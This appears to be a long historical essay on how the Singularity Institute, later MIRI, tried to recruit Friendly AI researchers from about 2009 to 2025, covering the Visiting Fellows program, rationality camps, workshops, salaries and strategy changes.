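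Sotala's diary also includes a rare account of Yudkowsky with the fellows. One Monday Yudkowsky came to the house for help with his book on rationality. He wrote slowly without the constant feedback he had got from blogging, and he wanted to see whether he would write more with somebody watching. He did, and Sotala agreed to keep coming back after a session at Yudkowsky's place in which Yudkowsky beat his daily word record. The book was supposed to bring in people like Herreshoff, who had spent his time with Yudkowsky on proofs.

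### What it cost and what came of it

In February 2011, the institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell that the Visiting Fellows program cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, more than a third of the institute's total expenses of around $500,000. They first said that every fellow received room, board and $1,500 a month, but then corrected this. Only Jasen Murray, who ran the program, and Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk received the money, while the others got just room and board. The three stipends came to $4,500 a month, and the remaining $10,500 or so presumably went to the house, food and travel.

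The staff also claimed that the program had "almost paid for itself" in donations. They gave no amounts and did not say who the donors were. The claim is believable, since Blume was planning to become that sort of donor. But fellows already cared about the institute's cause, and some would have donated without staying in the house. If the claim is true, the program cost the institute little; otherwise, the institute spent roughly enough on visitors to support five researchers, if it could have found them, on the $32,000 each that Yudkowsky had asked for in 2002.

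Fellows contributed to The Uncertain Future, two Singularity Summits, and several papers, some by staff and at least one drafted by a visitor. In early 2011 they were modelling friendliness, the nearest the program came to Yudkowsky's problem. They were also trying to formalise and revise updateless decision theory, a relative of Yudkowsky's timeless theory in which an agent chooses in advance the best rule for responding to whatever it later observes. Some of their other work concerned ways of raising human intelligence, and some concerned the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations, which may bear on humanity's own chances of spreading to the stars. By then de Blanc had submitted his paper for the Google conference, and he and Rayhawk were both preparing demonstrations for it.

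Hires are harder to trace. De Blanc and Rayhawk were on the same terms as the most favoured fellows, but Rayhawk had been travelling with Salamon before the first LessWrong group arrived, so the institute did not find him through the program. Murray's case shows the institute's priorities more clearly, since he was paid to look after visitors. None of the people in these accounts went from a short stay in the house to full-time research on Friendly AI while the program lasted.

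The institute never promised that the visiting fellows would become Friendly AI programmers. It described the program to Karnofsky as mostly a way to bring interesting people into contact with the staff for a few months. It left building a Friendly AI team for later, and the staff hoped that Yudkowsky would make useful connections for that team at the Google conference. Under "evangelism", they did list getting more people interested as groundwork for the team. So the program was meant to enlarge the pool from which somebody might one day choose a team, and it did.

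I still think the institute missed an opportunity. Yudkowsky believed no advertisement could describe the skills he needed, and he had found out what Herreshoff could do by working with him. A three-month stay is a far better test of those skills than an olympiad medal or a job description, and the institute was already paying for dozens of weeks of such stays. A fellow who wanted to be tested on the central problem could have spent a month working on it with Yudkowsky. Instead, the fellows chose among many small, useful jobs while Yudkowsky was busy with his book.

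### The Rationality Boot Camp

The program began to wind down when it lost its house in Santa Clara. In the autumn of 2010 the institute was moving it to larger, more permanent quarters in Berkeley, and November was to be its last month in Santa Clara. The institute had not arranged the permanent place by the time the program left. A LessWrong reader who hoped to visit in January 2011 could not find out where the program had gone, and asked in *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*. He was told that it had temporary arrangements and that he should write to Murray. In a comment on Karnofsky's notes, Murray wrote that the program in its current form would finish at the end of March 2011. A ten-week course would replace it, running from the first week of June to the middle of August.

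The course Murray planned in *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011) included almost no research. Participants would get up, meditate, cook, attend lectures and exercise together six days a week. They would practise betting at the right odds and taking account of what other people know. They would learn to draw in order to notice details they had been overlooking, and they would make requests they expected people to refuse in order to get over the fear of asking. At the end, some of them would go to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. The institute again covered room, board and airfare, but now set an application deadline, interviewed applicants by Skype, and expected them to have read at least some of Yudkowsky's essays.

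Murray himself compared the program to a university, writing that the institute was starting to build the course that universities would offer "if they actually wanted to teach you how to think". One reader calculated that if the days were as long as in the American army's basic training, the ten weeks would come to 660 hours, and each week would hold about one and a half times the class hours of an entire ordinary college course. He could see how exercise and drills would fill that time but was less sure about lessons in thinking. He also asked whether shared suffering was one of the goals, as it is for army recruits. A former fellow replied that the course was not intended to cause suffering, but that fear, frustration and self-doubt come with doing anything difficult and people need to learn to bear them. The first reader advised running a camp of one or two weeks first, finding out what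 went wrong, and building on what worked. Another reader would have been delighted to come for a week or two but could not give up a summer's wages.

Others worried about consent. One asked whether people could decline particular exercises, since she made a point of not doing things just because others expected her to. Another thought applicants needed detailed information beforehand, because such an immersive experience could have cult-like effects.

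The institute did add a shorter course. In late April it announced a one-week "mini-camp" in Berkeley, from 28 May to 4 June, for people who couldn't spare ten weeks. The organisers explained in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* that the institute was paying for it because it needed more rational and effective people who could train to do the research, fund it, or use their influence in other ways, and because "the old visiting fellows program" had shown that such ventures could work. The critic had wanted a short camp as a trial for the long one, but classes at the long camp began four days after the short one ended.

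*The first four days* (2011), the opening entry of a participant's blog about the boot camp, is friendly but unconvinced. He was sharing a house with ten other bright and interesting people and expected to enjoy himself. The teaching impressed him less. He could find little evidence for the strong claims behind a session on "non-violent communication." He had fun asking for free ice cream in at least three shops but doubted that it was useful. He had to stare into somebody's eyes for fifteen minutes and looked away five times. The exercise he liked best was to say what had actually caused him to hold a belief, instead of giving the arguments he would use to defend it.

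He also described a game in which everyone guessed the answer to an obscure trivia question, heard the others' guesses and reasons, and then guessed again. He noticed that he hadn't moved far enough towards the others' guesses, and thought that some of them had moved too far. Comparing both rounds of guesses with the correct answers could have shown whether listening made people more accurate, but the group did not keep proper records. Murray had promised to track which training worked best and to run A/B tests, which compare the results of people doing different versions of an exercise. With eleven people in the house, even careful records would have shown only very large effects.

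Salamon replied in the comments, suggesting that he throw himself into the exercises before judging them, because it is hard to change how you think while wondering whether you look silly. She still welcomed criticism, since "we're doing RBC mostly to learn how to run such programs". The first days included no class on AI. The institute, which two years earlier had been finding projects for its visitors, was now using them to learn how to teach.

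Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote on LessWrong as lukeprog, taught the staring exercise. When the blogger complained that nobody had explained its purpose, Muehlhauser replied that people comfortable with strong eye contact can use it when it helps them, such as when listening or talking to someone of high status. By August, LessWrong readers were discussing an appeal to fund his work at the institute. By the following June, he was its executive director and was asking them how to find a Friendly AI team.

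## The searches that followed, 2012 to 2026

Luke Muehlhauser, then living in Los Angeles, assumed he wasn't special enough to join the institute even as an unpaid visitor. Louie Helm, a volunteer who later joined its staff, talked him into it over Skype. Within nine months of that first contact, Muehlhauser went from intern to researcher to executive director. He told this story in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, recorded soon after his appointment, to encourage other people to apply. He also said his promotion had left the institute short of a researcher.

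A LessWrong reader had asked what the institute would tell someone as able as Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, if he offered to work on Friendly AI without pay. Muehlhauser answered that Tao was exactly the kind of person it needed, and named some problems to give him, including how an agent should make decisions when it can rewrite its own decision-making code, and how an AI can keep the same goals when its picture of the world changes. Nobody had written up these problems in full technical detail, because that took researchers and money, and the institute was short of both.

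When asked what he would do with $100 million, Muehlhauser said he would probably try to persuade each of the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and formal philosophers of the importance of the institute's mission, and offer those he persuaded enough money to join. He said he would also hire several administrators like Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, to get them working together in one building. In June 2012 he published a plan for the institute, which had less than $100 million.

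### Six traits and a number close to zero

*Building toward a Friendly AI team*, which had started the argument about olympiad medals, listed five requirements besides mathematical ability. Members had to be trustworthy, because most of the work would concern AI designs that could be dangerous in the hands of less careful people. They had to be altruistic, since the fate of humanity might depend on them, and hard-working, since the problem was so difficult. They needed a deep commitment to reducing the risk from AI, because otherwise a hedge fund or Google might hire them away and they would take dangerous knowledge with them. They also had to be unusually rational, partly to avoid philosophical confusion and partly to work well as a group.

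Muehlhauser called these people "superhero mathematicians" and admitted that the number who qualified "may be very close to 0", especially because they also had to be committed to AI risk. He gave no figures, but a made-up example shows how he could be right. About 550 students compete in the IMO each year and roughly half of them win medals, so the example starts with 300 medallists and assumes that all of them are good enough at mathematics. The other shares below are guesses, used only to illustrate the arithmetic.

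| Trait | Assumed share who have it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical ability | all | 300 |
| Trustworthy | 1 in 2 | 150 |
| Altruistic | 1 in 5 | 30 |
| Hard-working | 1 in 2 | 15 |
| Committed to reducing AI risk | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| Unusually rational | 1 in 5 | 0.03 |

With these guesses, the contest produces one suitable person about every 33 years. But the result is very sensitive to the guesses. Doubling each of the last five shares multiplies it by 32, to about one person a year. The calculation also assumes that the traits are independent, but a rational and altruistic person is probably more likely than others to care about AI risk after hearing the argument. Muehlhauser was also willing to take people of medal standard who had never entered a contest, so the real pool was larger.

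The commitment row does most of the damage, and it is also the one that teaching could change most easily. Muehlhauser considered mathematical ability the most fixed of the traits, so he proposed to look for that first and develop the rest in five steps:

1. Find people with the necessary mathematical ability.
2. Train them in rationality and teach them about AI risk.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed and rational.
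4. Choose the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined of those.
5. Try them out for three months and pick the best few.

In the example, if the second step raised the committed share from 1 in 100 to 1 in 3, one person a year would qualify. The three-month trial was also a sensible addition, because Yudkowsky had discovered Herreshoff's ability by working with him.

Muehlhauser did not think it obvious that the institute should host the team, but he argued that the preparations were worth making anyway because they would produce a better-run organisation and a group of very able people who cared about AI risk. Much of his plan was therefore ordinary administration, such as hiring a bookkeeper, improving the website and building up an endowment to pay the main researchers.

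### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer on decision theory, thought that some of the six traits conflicted. In his view, a highly rational person would still be very uncertain about morality, and so might not come across as altruistic. He thought the institute should prefer a more rational candidate to a more altruistic one if it had to choose. He also saw a conflict between rationality and deep commitment, because a rational person might conclude that reducing AI risk was probably the best thing to work on and still be ready to drop it if the evidence changed. He most wanted to add a strong suspicion that every idea contains flaws to the list of traits. He also asked how a team with only one philosophical thinker would catch that person's mistakes.

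The institute wanted commitment partly because it feared that people would leave with its secrets. Another reader answered that if its safety depended on half a dozen researchers keeping perfect secrecy, by its own standards it should not be trying to build a Friendly AI. Someone else thought it might help to have a former member at Google, who could warn each organisation about the other's mistakes.

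Dai raised a larger problem in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, also from 2012. People at the institute usually said it was too early to know whether a Friendly AI was feasible, and that a team should investigate before anybody gave up. Dai accepted this but pointed out that the investigation was itself risky. The researchers might overestimate their abilities, refuse to abandon years of work, or grow attached to being Friendly AI researchers. If the team did decide to stop, a member who disagreed might leave and use what they had learned to start a rival project.

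Several readers suggested relying on checks instead of on people of exceptional character. One described a NASA software group in which the testers had a semi-antagonistic relationship with the programmers. Dai liked the way cryptographers choose a standard, in which dozens of teams submit designs and attack each other's, but doubted that a Friendly AI organisation would have enough people or money for it. Another reader suggested a method from publishing, in which two proofreaders check the same book separately and the publisher uses the overlap between the errors they find to estimate how many both missed. This works best if the two make unrelated mistakes, which would be hard to arrange in a small group that had learned the subject from the same essays.

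In 2013 Muehlhauser replied that the institute, by then called MIRI, was "still years away" from recruiting a Friendly AI team, let alone building the AI. He thought the chances of any nonprofit building a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI were "pretty slim". He expected most of MIRI's value to come from other work, such as bringing together very able young people and getting them to work on Friendly AI theory, strategy or effective altruism. This was a large change from the founders' expectation that their team would build the first AI, though Muehlhauser noted that Yudkowsky was more confident than he was that MIRI should eventually try to build one.

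Dai objected that all the proposed checks at least doubled the resources needed, slowing a careful team relative to people who ignored the problem. He also feared that mathematicians who came for an interesting puzzle would follow it into work that made AI more powerful. He wanted MIRI to recruit people for strategy, where he saw a shortage of talent and no such danger. Muehlhauser replied that most of MIRI's publications were already about strategy, and argued that an AI with more safety work behind it would be better than one with less, even if MIRI did not build it. His second point holds only if the safety work doesn't also bring AGI closer, which Dai doubted.

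In August 2013, in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Dai asked why anyone should expect a Friendly AI team to solve a wide range of philosophical problems completely and correctly, when philosophers have seldom done so. Choosing programmers for the six traits does not resolve this doubt, because the world's best philosophers have also been intelligent and determined.

### Looking for the young

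Another of Muehlhauser's June 2012 posts, *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, had described how to find the mathematicians. He wanted young people because he thought they were more open to radical ideas, had not yet settled into careers, and were better at inventing new mathematics.

A reader asked Muehlhauser whether he would turn away Edward Witten, an eminent mathematical physicist then about 60, and remarked that Yudkowsky, at 32, was getting a bit old himself. Muehlhauser said the institute was not closed to older people. Another reader looked up a 1988 review of research on age and achievement. It found that mathematicians produced most in their late twenties or early thirties and later fell to less than a quarter of that rate, but that the average quality of each contribution did not change with age. The same reader then remembered having cited studies that showed middle-aged scientists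 were the most productive. Someone explained that the 1988 review drew largely on older data. The case for recruiting young people was therefore weaker than Muehlhauser made it sound, although students were easier to persuade to change their plans.

The institute's main project for students was SPARC, a summer camp for gifted teenagers that would run for a week in August and cost about $30,000. It would teach rationality but not existential risk, in the hope of drawing students towards doing good effectively in general. One reader doubted that this would work better than letting the established mathematics camps teach these students and approaching them when they were older, since those camps had more money, long experience and very good teachers. The reply was that the other camps did not teach what SPARC taught or put students in touch with the institute. SPARC overlapped with three of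 the seven best-known camps, but the organisers had already filled it by writing to students they wanted.

Muehlhauser considered Yudkowsky's fan fiction one of the institute's best recruiting tools. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky was publishing free online, retells the story with a Harry who grew up learning science. According to Muehlhauser, a surprisingly large share of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it, though he gave no figures. In the recorded interview he had credited it with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money from the 2011 summer appeal. He had also said that it brought in several valuable people, which he had not expected. He now wanted to print the opening chapters cheaply in Taiwan and hand them out in leading departments.

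The institute also considered sending bright students copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection from Oxford University Press. A reader warned that unsolicited books might make the institute look like a crank organisation. The institute would need more money before it could sponsor the IMO itself or build a network of mathematicians who could each talk to promising students and pass them on to the next person.

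The last idea was to publish a list, *Open Problems in Friendly AI*, to attract people who found the problems interesting even if they did not think AI was dangerous. It was the most promising idea because it would give outsiders something to do. Under the same post, a 20-year-old in his second year of university mathematics wrote that he already accepted the case for reducing AI risk and would love to be a researcher. He asked how to find out whether he was good enough and which textbooks to read. A list of problems would have let him try, but for the moment the institute could only ask him to write to Louie Helm.

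### Mathematicians in 2013

The institute became MIRI in early 2013 and announced in April that it would concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI, 2013). It gave up most of its other work. It had already spun off its rationality training as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and Singularity University, a separate organisation, had acquired the Summit.

Muehlhauser told LessWrong readers that MIRI wanted great mathematicians at this stage, not great programmers. He said most of the open problems were still philosophical, and the main job was to state them precisely enough for somebody to solve them. This would probably take new mathematics, and clever programming might matter later. One reader objected to his phrase "new fundamental math" because existing mathematics can express most problems and nobody yet knew what this one required. Muehlhauser agreed to drop the word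 "fundamental".

He put mathematics ahead of philosophy and strategy partly for reasons of recruitment. Very few people could do good strategic research, and newcomers had trouble catching up because most of it had not been written down. But a mathematician could understand a precise problem quickly and enjoy it without caring about AI. MIRI had recently put a draft result on its blog, and within hours Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on it.

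That result came from a week-long workshop of four people in November 2012. It concerned a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s, which says that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The workshop's system gives each sentence a probability instead. It avoids the contradiction because it can describe its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. This was also progress on a similar problem that had held Yudkowsky up for years, his difficulty with programs that trust their own proofs.

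MIRI decided to hold more workshops before hiring anybody. A small workshop cost about $5,000, so MIRI could try many people and many ways of working for less than a researcher's salary. It said it might not hire any mathematicians that year. In July, its *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013) still described recruiting enough mathematicians to launch a team as work that would take several years.

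MIRI's *2013 in Review* is the best surviving record of any of these searches because it counts applicants. MIRI held five workshops with 35 different researchers. Since June it had received 227 serious applications to attend, had judged 60 people promising, and still had 47 applications to finish processing. By the end of the year, 23 of the 60 had come to a workshop. MIRI had previously known little or nothing about roughly half of those 23. It expected to hire two participants in the first half of 2014.

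Muehlhauser had therefore found dozens of plausible people within about a year and a half of writing that the number might be close to zero. The two numbers are not comparable, because people did not need all six traits to spend a week in Berkeley. Of the 35 participants, 15 had doctorates and three were professors of some rank. Most of the rest were graduate students or independent researchers, and nearly all were under 30. MIRI had explained in June 2012 why it preferred young people, but it now thought it needed more experienced ones, who would know the related results and how to write a paper that reviewers would accept.

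The workshops also tested whether people had to care about AI risk to help. MIRI found that outsiders could do much of the work as ordinary logic, philosophy or computer science, and it located earlier academic research on every problem that Yudkowsky had described. But the people who made the most progress by far were those who thought about the problems as parts of Friendly AI. Others could work all day on a closely related subject and produce nothing useful for Friendly AI. This supports Muehlhauser's fifth trait, commitment, though he had asked for it to stop people from leaving and it turned out to help them choose what to work on.

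The most common complaints from the top researchers he approached were that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or was so unclear that understanding it took more effort than they wanted to make. The promised list of problems was coming slowly. The paper on self-modifying programs had taken about two months of researchers' time. In October, according to Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said his next job was to describe a batch of open problems as fast as possible, perhaps drafting them first on Facebook, and that other people would then turn his notes into readable posts.

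At the end of 2013, MIRI had five full-time employees, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Muehlhauser defended the ratio by saying that good administrators were easier to find than good researchers and freed the researchers from work on grant applications and events.

MIRI found Nate Soares, its most successful recruit of that year, through a web page that listed recommended university-level courses and textbooks for people who wanted to do its kind of research. The 20-year-old had asked for roughly this kind of list. About a dozen people wrote to MIRI about the page. Soares worked through several of the textbooks fast enough to attend a workshop before the end of the year. He was an engineer at Google, whose staff Yudkowsky had called "not nearly high-end enough" in 2009. He joined MIRI in 2014 and later succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director.

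Soares came to describe an ideal researcher who differed from the one in the 2012 plan, someone who had their own view of everything that designing a safe AI would require and chose their problems based on that view. In the arrangement with Herreshoff, Yudkowsky had mostly supplied the direction and Herreshoff the proofs, whereas Soares was asking every recruit to supply both.

### Engineers again, 2017 to 2020

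MIRI began looking for programmers again in 2017. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, it said it wanted "exceptional software engineers" to try some of its ideas in working code, alongside the theoretical research. Unlike in 2004, it had enough money to expand quickly if it could find the people. It aimed to hire about ten research staff in two years.

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained the new research in general terms and made the case to engineers for joining. The research aimed at "deconfusion", MIRI's word for being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. The update also announced that MIRI would keep its research private unless it had a reason to publish. Engineers considering a job there could learn why MIRI thought the work mattered but could not read most of it before deciding, much as Emerson's readers in 2004 had to take the AI's design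 on trust.

Recruitment worked this time. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reported three new research staff by the spring of 2019, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. MIRI now expected six to eight hires by the end of the year and thought nine or ten possible. It had made eight by the end of 2019, and a ninth, due to start in February, would bring the research team to 20. It had projected a budget of about $6.8 million for 2020, more than thirteen times what the institute was spending in 2011.

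MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research directions MIRI had started in 2017, and said that its research leaders were now looking for more promising ones. The LessWrong version of the update quotes Soares as saying that the 2017 directions had "at this point, largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) added that MIRI was scaling this work back.

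MIRI had enough money to skip its winter fundraiser, so money was not the problem. Most of its staff had moved to more rural areas that March because of the pandemic, but MIRI said it was largely happy with the new arrangements. Because the research was private, outsiders can't tell whether the engineers were the wrong people, the ideas were wrong or the problem was too hard. Of its public research that year, MIRI found the mathematical work most interesting, including Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames*, a way of describing how an agent and its surroundings divide up the world.

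### Whether money can buy geniuses

In June 2022 Yudkowsky rejected Muehlhauser's earlier idea for the $100 million. He argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that a funder could not pay proven geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great work on alignment, the newer name for the problem of getting an AI's goals right.

Yudkowsky argued that these people had proved themselves in fields where anyone can soon see whether a result is good, and that they might do much worse where nobody can. Their choice of those fields may also reflect what they look for in a problem. They probably would not know where the real difficulties lay or be able to tell good alignment work from bad. The funders couldn't tell either, unless Yudkowsky checked everything himself, and he did not have the stamina for that. He conceded that very talented people in their twenties who were interested and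 had done the reading had a better chance than a random person. But he preferred to promise large sums, paid afterwards, to whoever produced good work.

This fits badly with what he wrote in 2009, when he wanted olympiad winners because he thought early success in something difficult was the best available sign of talent. Olympiads are an extreme example of a field where work is marked quickly and with certainty. He could reconcile the two views by saying that a medal is a reason to interview someone but not to pay them $5 million, which is roughly how he had treated Herreshoff.

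One reply was that nobody had properly tried. That same month a LessWrong reader asked whether anyone had attempted to persuade Tao or other top mathematicians to work on alignment. Trying would take little money or effort relative to what Yudkowsky thought was at stake, and at the 2012 workshop a few able people had made progress on one of his problems in a week. The 2013 workshops led to less independent work than Muehlhauser hoped, but they gave participants only a day or two of tutorials. A mathematician on a salary for several years might learn much more about where the difficulties are.

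Yudkowsky also argued in the essay that a person able to do the central research would have written such a list without reading his, and he took the lack of other lists as a sign of how few such people there were. Paul Christiano, the silver medallist who had helped with MIRI's early mathematics, answered that the list was mostly rhetoric or teaching, that other researchers had no particular reason to spend time writing one, and that its choice of topics reflected Yudkowsky's own interests. Yudkowsky's test closely resembles the one on the seed AI programmer page, where the right reader needed only a hint, and under both, people who see the problem differently count as unable to see it.

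His point about judging the work is harder to answer. If only one person can recognise good alignment research, paying more researchers just produces more papers for that person to read. But other people in the field were regularly judging each other's work, and his argument holds only if they were all bad at it.

### Policy, communication and machines

MIRI stopped treating its own technical research as the main hope. In October 2023 Malo Bourgon, one of the four administrators ten years earlier, became its chief executive. He wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would therefore put policy and communication first, and try to persuade governments and the public to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI.

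A reader who welcomed the change asked in a comment on the update whether the staff could do the new work. The reader thought MIRI had probably hired them for their technical knowledge, general rationality and optimism about solving alignment, and that the new work might need quite different skills. MIRI dealt with this largely by hiring new people. Its growth since then has been in communications and in technical governance, the study of how governments could set limits on AI and check that everyone keeps to them. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for an international halt.

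In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, somebody asked why a donor should choose MIRI over other safety organisations. An employee, speaking personally, called the book and the earlier mathematical research on agents clear successes. The employee said a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet at the time but had produced essentially nothing. The employee had reason to favour MIRI, but was willing to mention a failure during a fundraiser.

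Other organisations now do most of the recruiting that MIRI once did almost alone. Stephen McAleese, who counts the staff of safety organisations, estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. Nobody has checked how many of the 600 have Muehlhauser's six traits, and most of them work on existing AI models rather than a theory for a future one. But Muehlhauser had expected a deep commitment to reducing AI risk to be the rarest trait, and hundreds of people have now made a career of reducing that risk.

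Mathematical ability has also become less scarce because of AI. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had scored 35 points out of 42 on that year's IMO problems, enough for a gold medal. In the same month Anthropic described AI agents that examine other models for hidden goals, which is a small part of alignment research. A team can now use a machine for the kind of problem-solving that the institute spent years looking for in teenagers. Yudkowsky estimated that such problem-solving was only about 5 per cent of the difficulty, and that the rest was finding a theorem worth proving. A machine that also chose the theorems would take over much more of the job. But it would have to be trustworthy, as the institute required its people to be, and somebody would still have to judge whether its alignment research was good.

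## Why so few were found or kept

Nine people did research for the institute between 2000 and 2011, according to its documents, staff interviews and mailing-list records. Some were employees, some lived on a stipend, and one was a student who worked closely with Yudkowsky. A dash in the last column means no later post appears in these sources.

| Person | When | Position | Work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
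| Eliezer Yudkowsky | From July 2000 | Research fellow | Theory of Friendly AI, then essays and books on rationality | Stayed |
| Michael Wilson | June 2004 to at least November 2005 | Associate researcher | Small experimental AI programs | – |
| Marcello Herreshoff | Summers and a longer spell, mid to late 2000s | Student collaborator | Mathematics of self-modifying programs | Wrote a paper on the subject with Yudkowsky in 2013 |
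| Ben Goertzel | 2008 to about 2010 | Director of Research | OpenCog, an AGI project | Continued OpenCog, stayed on as an adviser |
| Anna Salamon | By April 2009 | Researcher | Visiting Fellows program, papers for academics | Led the Center for Applied Rationality |
| Peter de Blanc | By February 2011 | Research fellow | Conference paper and demonstration | – |
| Steve Rayhawk | By February 2011 | Researcher on a stipend | Survey of AGI research, conference demonstration | – |
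| Carl Shulman | Volunteer by 2009, hired in autumn 2011 | Researcher | Papers on arms control and on the motives of AI systems | Still contributing in 2012 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Intern, then hired in September 2011 | Research fellow | Strategic plan, introductory papers | Executive director from late 2011, joined GiveWell in 2015 |

The institute found only nine people in eleven years and kept fewer. At the end of 2013, Yudkowsky was its only full-time researcher. Only Wilson and Goertzel had worked mainly on AI software, the job advertised on the seed AI programmer page, and Goertzel was building his own design.

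Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, explained how his post as the institute's Director of Research ended. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, jointly provided the first money for OpenCog, an open-source project based on Novamente's code. He took the title of Director of Research but never directed any research except OpenCog. The relationship faded after Emerson handed the leadership of the institute to Michael Vassar, and Goertzel gave up the title when OpenCog no longer fitted the institute's plans. He described this as ordinary for a small start-up. For most of the others, there is evidence about their working conditions but not about their own reasons for leaving.

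### Were the right people too rare?

Muehlhauser thought in 2012 that the number of suitable people might be close to zero, and the institute's small numbers fit that view. So does an estimate by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became a donor to the institute. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a published phone conversation and email exchange, he said he knew of only two to five research groups in the world that cared about the safety of advanced AI.

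Tallinn counted only people who already worked on the problem, though, and the institute never counted how many others could have. It tested very few candidates, and Yudkowsky had dismissed Google's engineers without testing them. In 2012 a LessWrong commenter told him that he underestimated ordinary AI researchers as well, and named eleven, including Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Judea Pearl. Yudkowsky agreed that Peter Norvig, at least, had been much more sensible about Friendly AI than the people who called themselves AGI researchers. Russell and Hinton, both researchers of the highest ability, later became prominent for warning about the risks of AI. They might never have joined a small nonprofit in Berkeley, but they belonged to a group that the institute had mostly dismissed.

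### Did the job description put people off?

Some readers of the seed AI programmer page took it as a warning to stay away. Their complaints probably understate the effect, because they come from people still interested enough to be reading LessWrong years later. Anyone who read the page in 2004, lost interest and took another job had no reason to write about it.

Even Muehlhauser thought he wasn't special enough, more than a year after Salamon had urged timid readers to apply anyway. The institute's reputation for wanting only geniuses seems to have outlasted the page that helped create it.

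But the welcoming calls of 2009 and 2010 brought in dozens of visitors without producing a Friendly AI team, and Goertzel's polite, practical advertisement of 2002 had not filled his team either. The forbidding page can explain a shortage of applicants, but not why the institute gave so few of its applicants a place in the central research.

### Pay

The institute's staff told Karnofsky its salaries in February 2011. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 a year, president Vassar $60,000, chief operating officer Amy Willey about $50,000, and Salamon $36,000. De Blanc and Rayhawk received only their stipends, which came to $18,000 a year, and room and board.

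These were low wages for the San Francisco Bay Area, and a programmer or mathematician with other offers would have given up a lot of money to earn what Salamon did. The jobs were not very secure either. The institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, and $250,000 of that came from Peter Thiel, so a recruit would have been relying on his continued interest for about two-fifths of the budget.

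The institute could have paid more people, however. In the best case its income exceeded its expenses by about $200,000, enough for five more researchers at Salamon's salary. The staff liked to have a slight surplus in case they ran into "great people" they wanted to hire. They told Karnofsky they had no immediate plans that needed more money, though some projects, such as better living and working space, might need it. The Friendly AI project itself, which would cost several million dollars a year, still had no team. Tallinn agreed that the institute seemed to have enough for what it was doing.

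Lack of money explains the shortage of programmers much better in the early years than in the later ones. In 2004 the institute could barely support Yudkowsky and could not afford a second salary. By 2011 it had set aside money for exceptional people but was not finding them, although the size of the salaries may have affected who considered working there.

### Google and other employers

The institute's staff told Karnofsky that a "friend of the community" had been hired for Google's AGI team, and that another might follow. They offered this as a sign that outsiders respected the institute's circle. It also means that Google, rather than the institute, was hiring capable people from that circle.

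People could agree with Yudkowsky without working for him. Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led AGI development at Google, as telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit that he was right. Shane Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 about the order of the work, went on to co-found DeepMind, which had raised several million dollars in venture capital by 2012. By the middle of 2012, Daniel Dewey, one of the institute's research associates (outside collaborators, not staff), had taken a job at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that also studied AI risk and could offer an academic post.

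However, nobody in these records reports turning down a research job at the institute for a better one. The one recorded refusal came from a LessWrong regular, who declined an invitation to become a research associate because he would feel less free to criticise or defend the institute. Google's offers would matter most if the institute had also been making offers, but it seems to have made very few.

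### Nothing definite to work on

In late 2011 Muehlhauser estimated that the institute had thirty to forty papers "just waiting to be written". The conceptual work was done, he said, and existed in blog posts, emails and people's heads, but he needed researchers to write it up. Researchers would want to read at least some of those papers before deciding to join, so the lack of papers made it harder to recruit the people who could write them.

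When the institute did describe a problem in public, people worked on it. Yudkowsky had posted a few open questions in decision theory on LessWrong, and readers proposed solutions and criticised each other's. Most of these readers were not employees of the institute, and he had not interviewed them. Their discussion led to a workshop and a mailing list that was still active in 2011. Muehlhauser compared this work to the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers put an unsolved problem on his blog in 2009 and invited anyone to help. After 37 days and 800 comments from 27 people, Gowers was confident that they had solved a harder version of the problem.

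The institute's defence is that nobody could yet state most of the subject this precisely, and that doing so was most of the work. This is a fair reason for not having a long list of problems in 2004. It is less convincing for 2011, when Muehlhauser named five in an interview, including how to make an AI care about the world instead of a reward signal. All five were vague, but a mathematician could have started by making one of them more precise.

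The Visiting Fellows program did not fill the gap. According to someone with inside knowledge, the program gave points for conference papers and for karma, the score LessWrong readers give each other's posts, but not for any administrative work other than cleaning the house and giving people lifts.

### Changing plans

The institute's staff told Karnofsky that they had few impressive results because they had done "a lot of changing paths". They gave the example of Flare, which they thought could have taken off.

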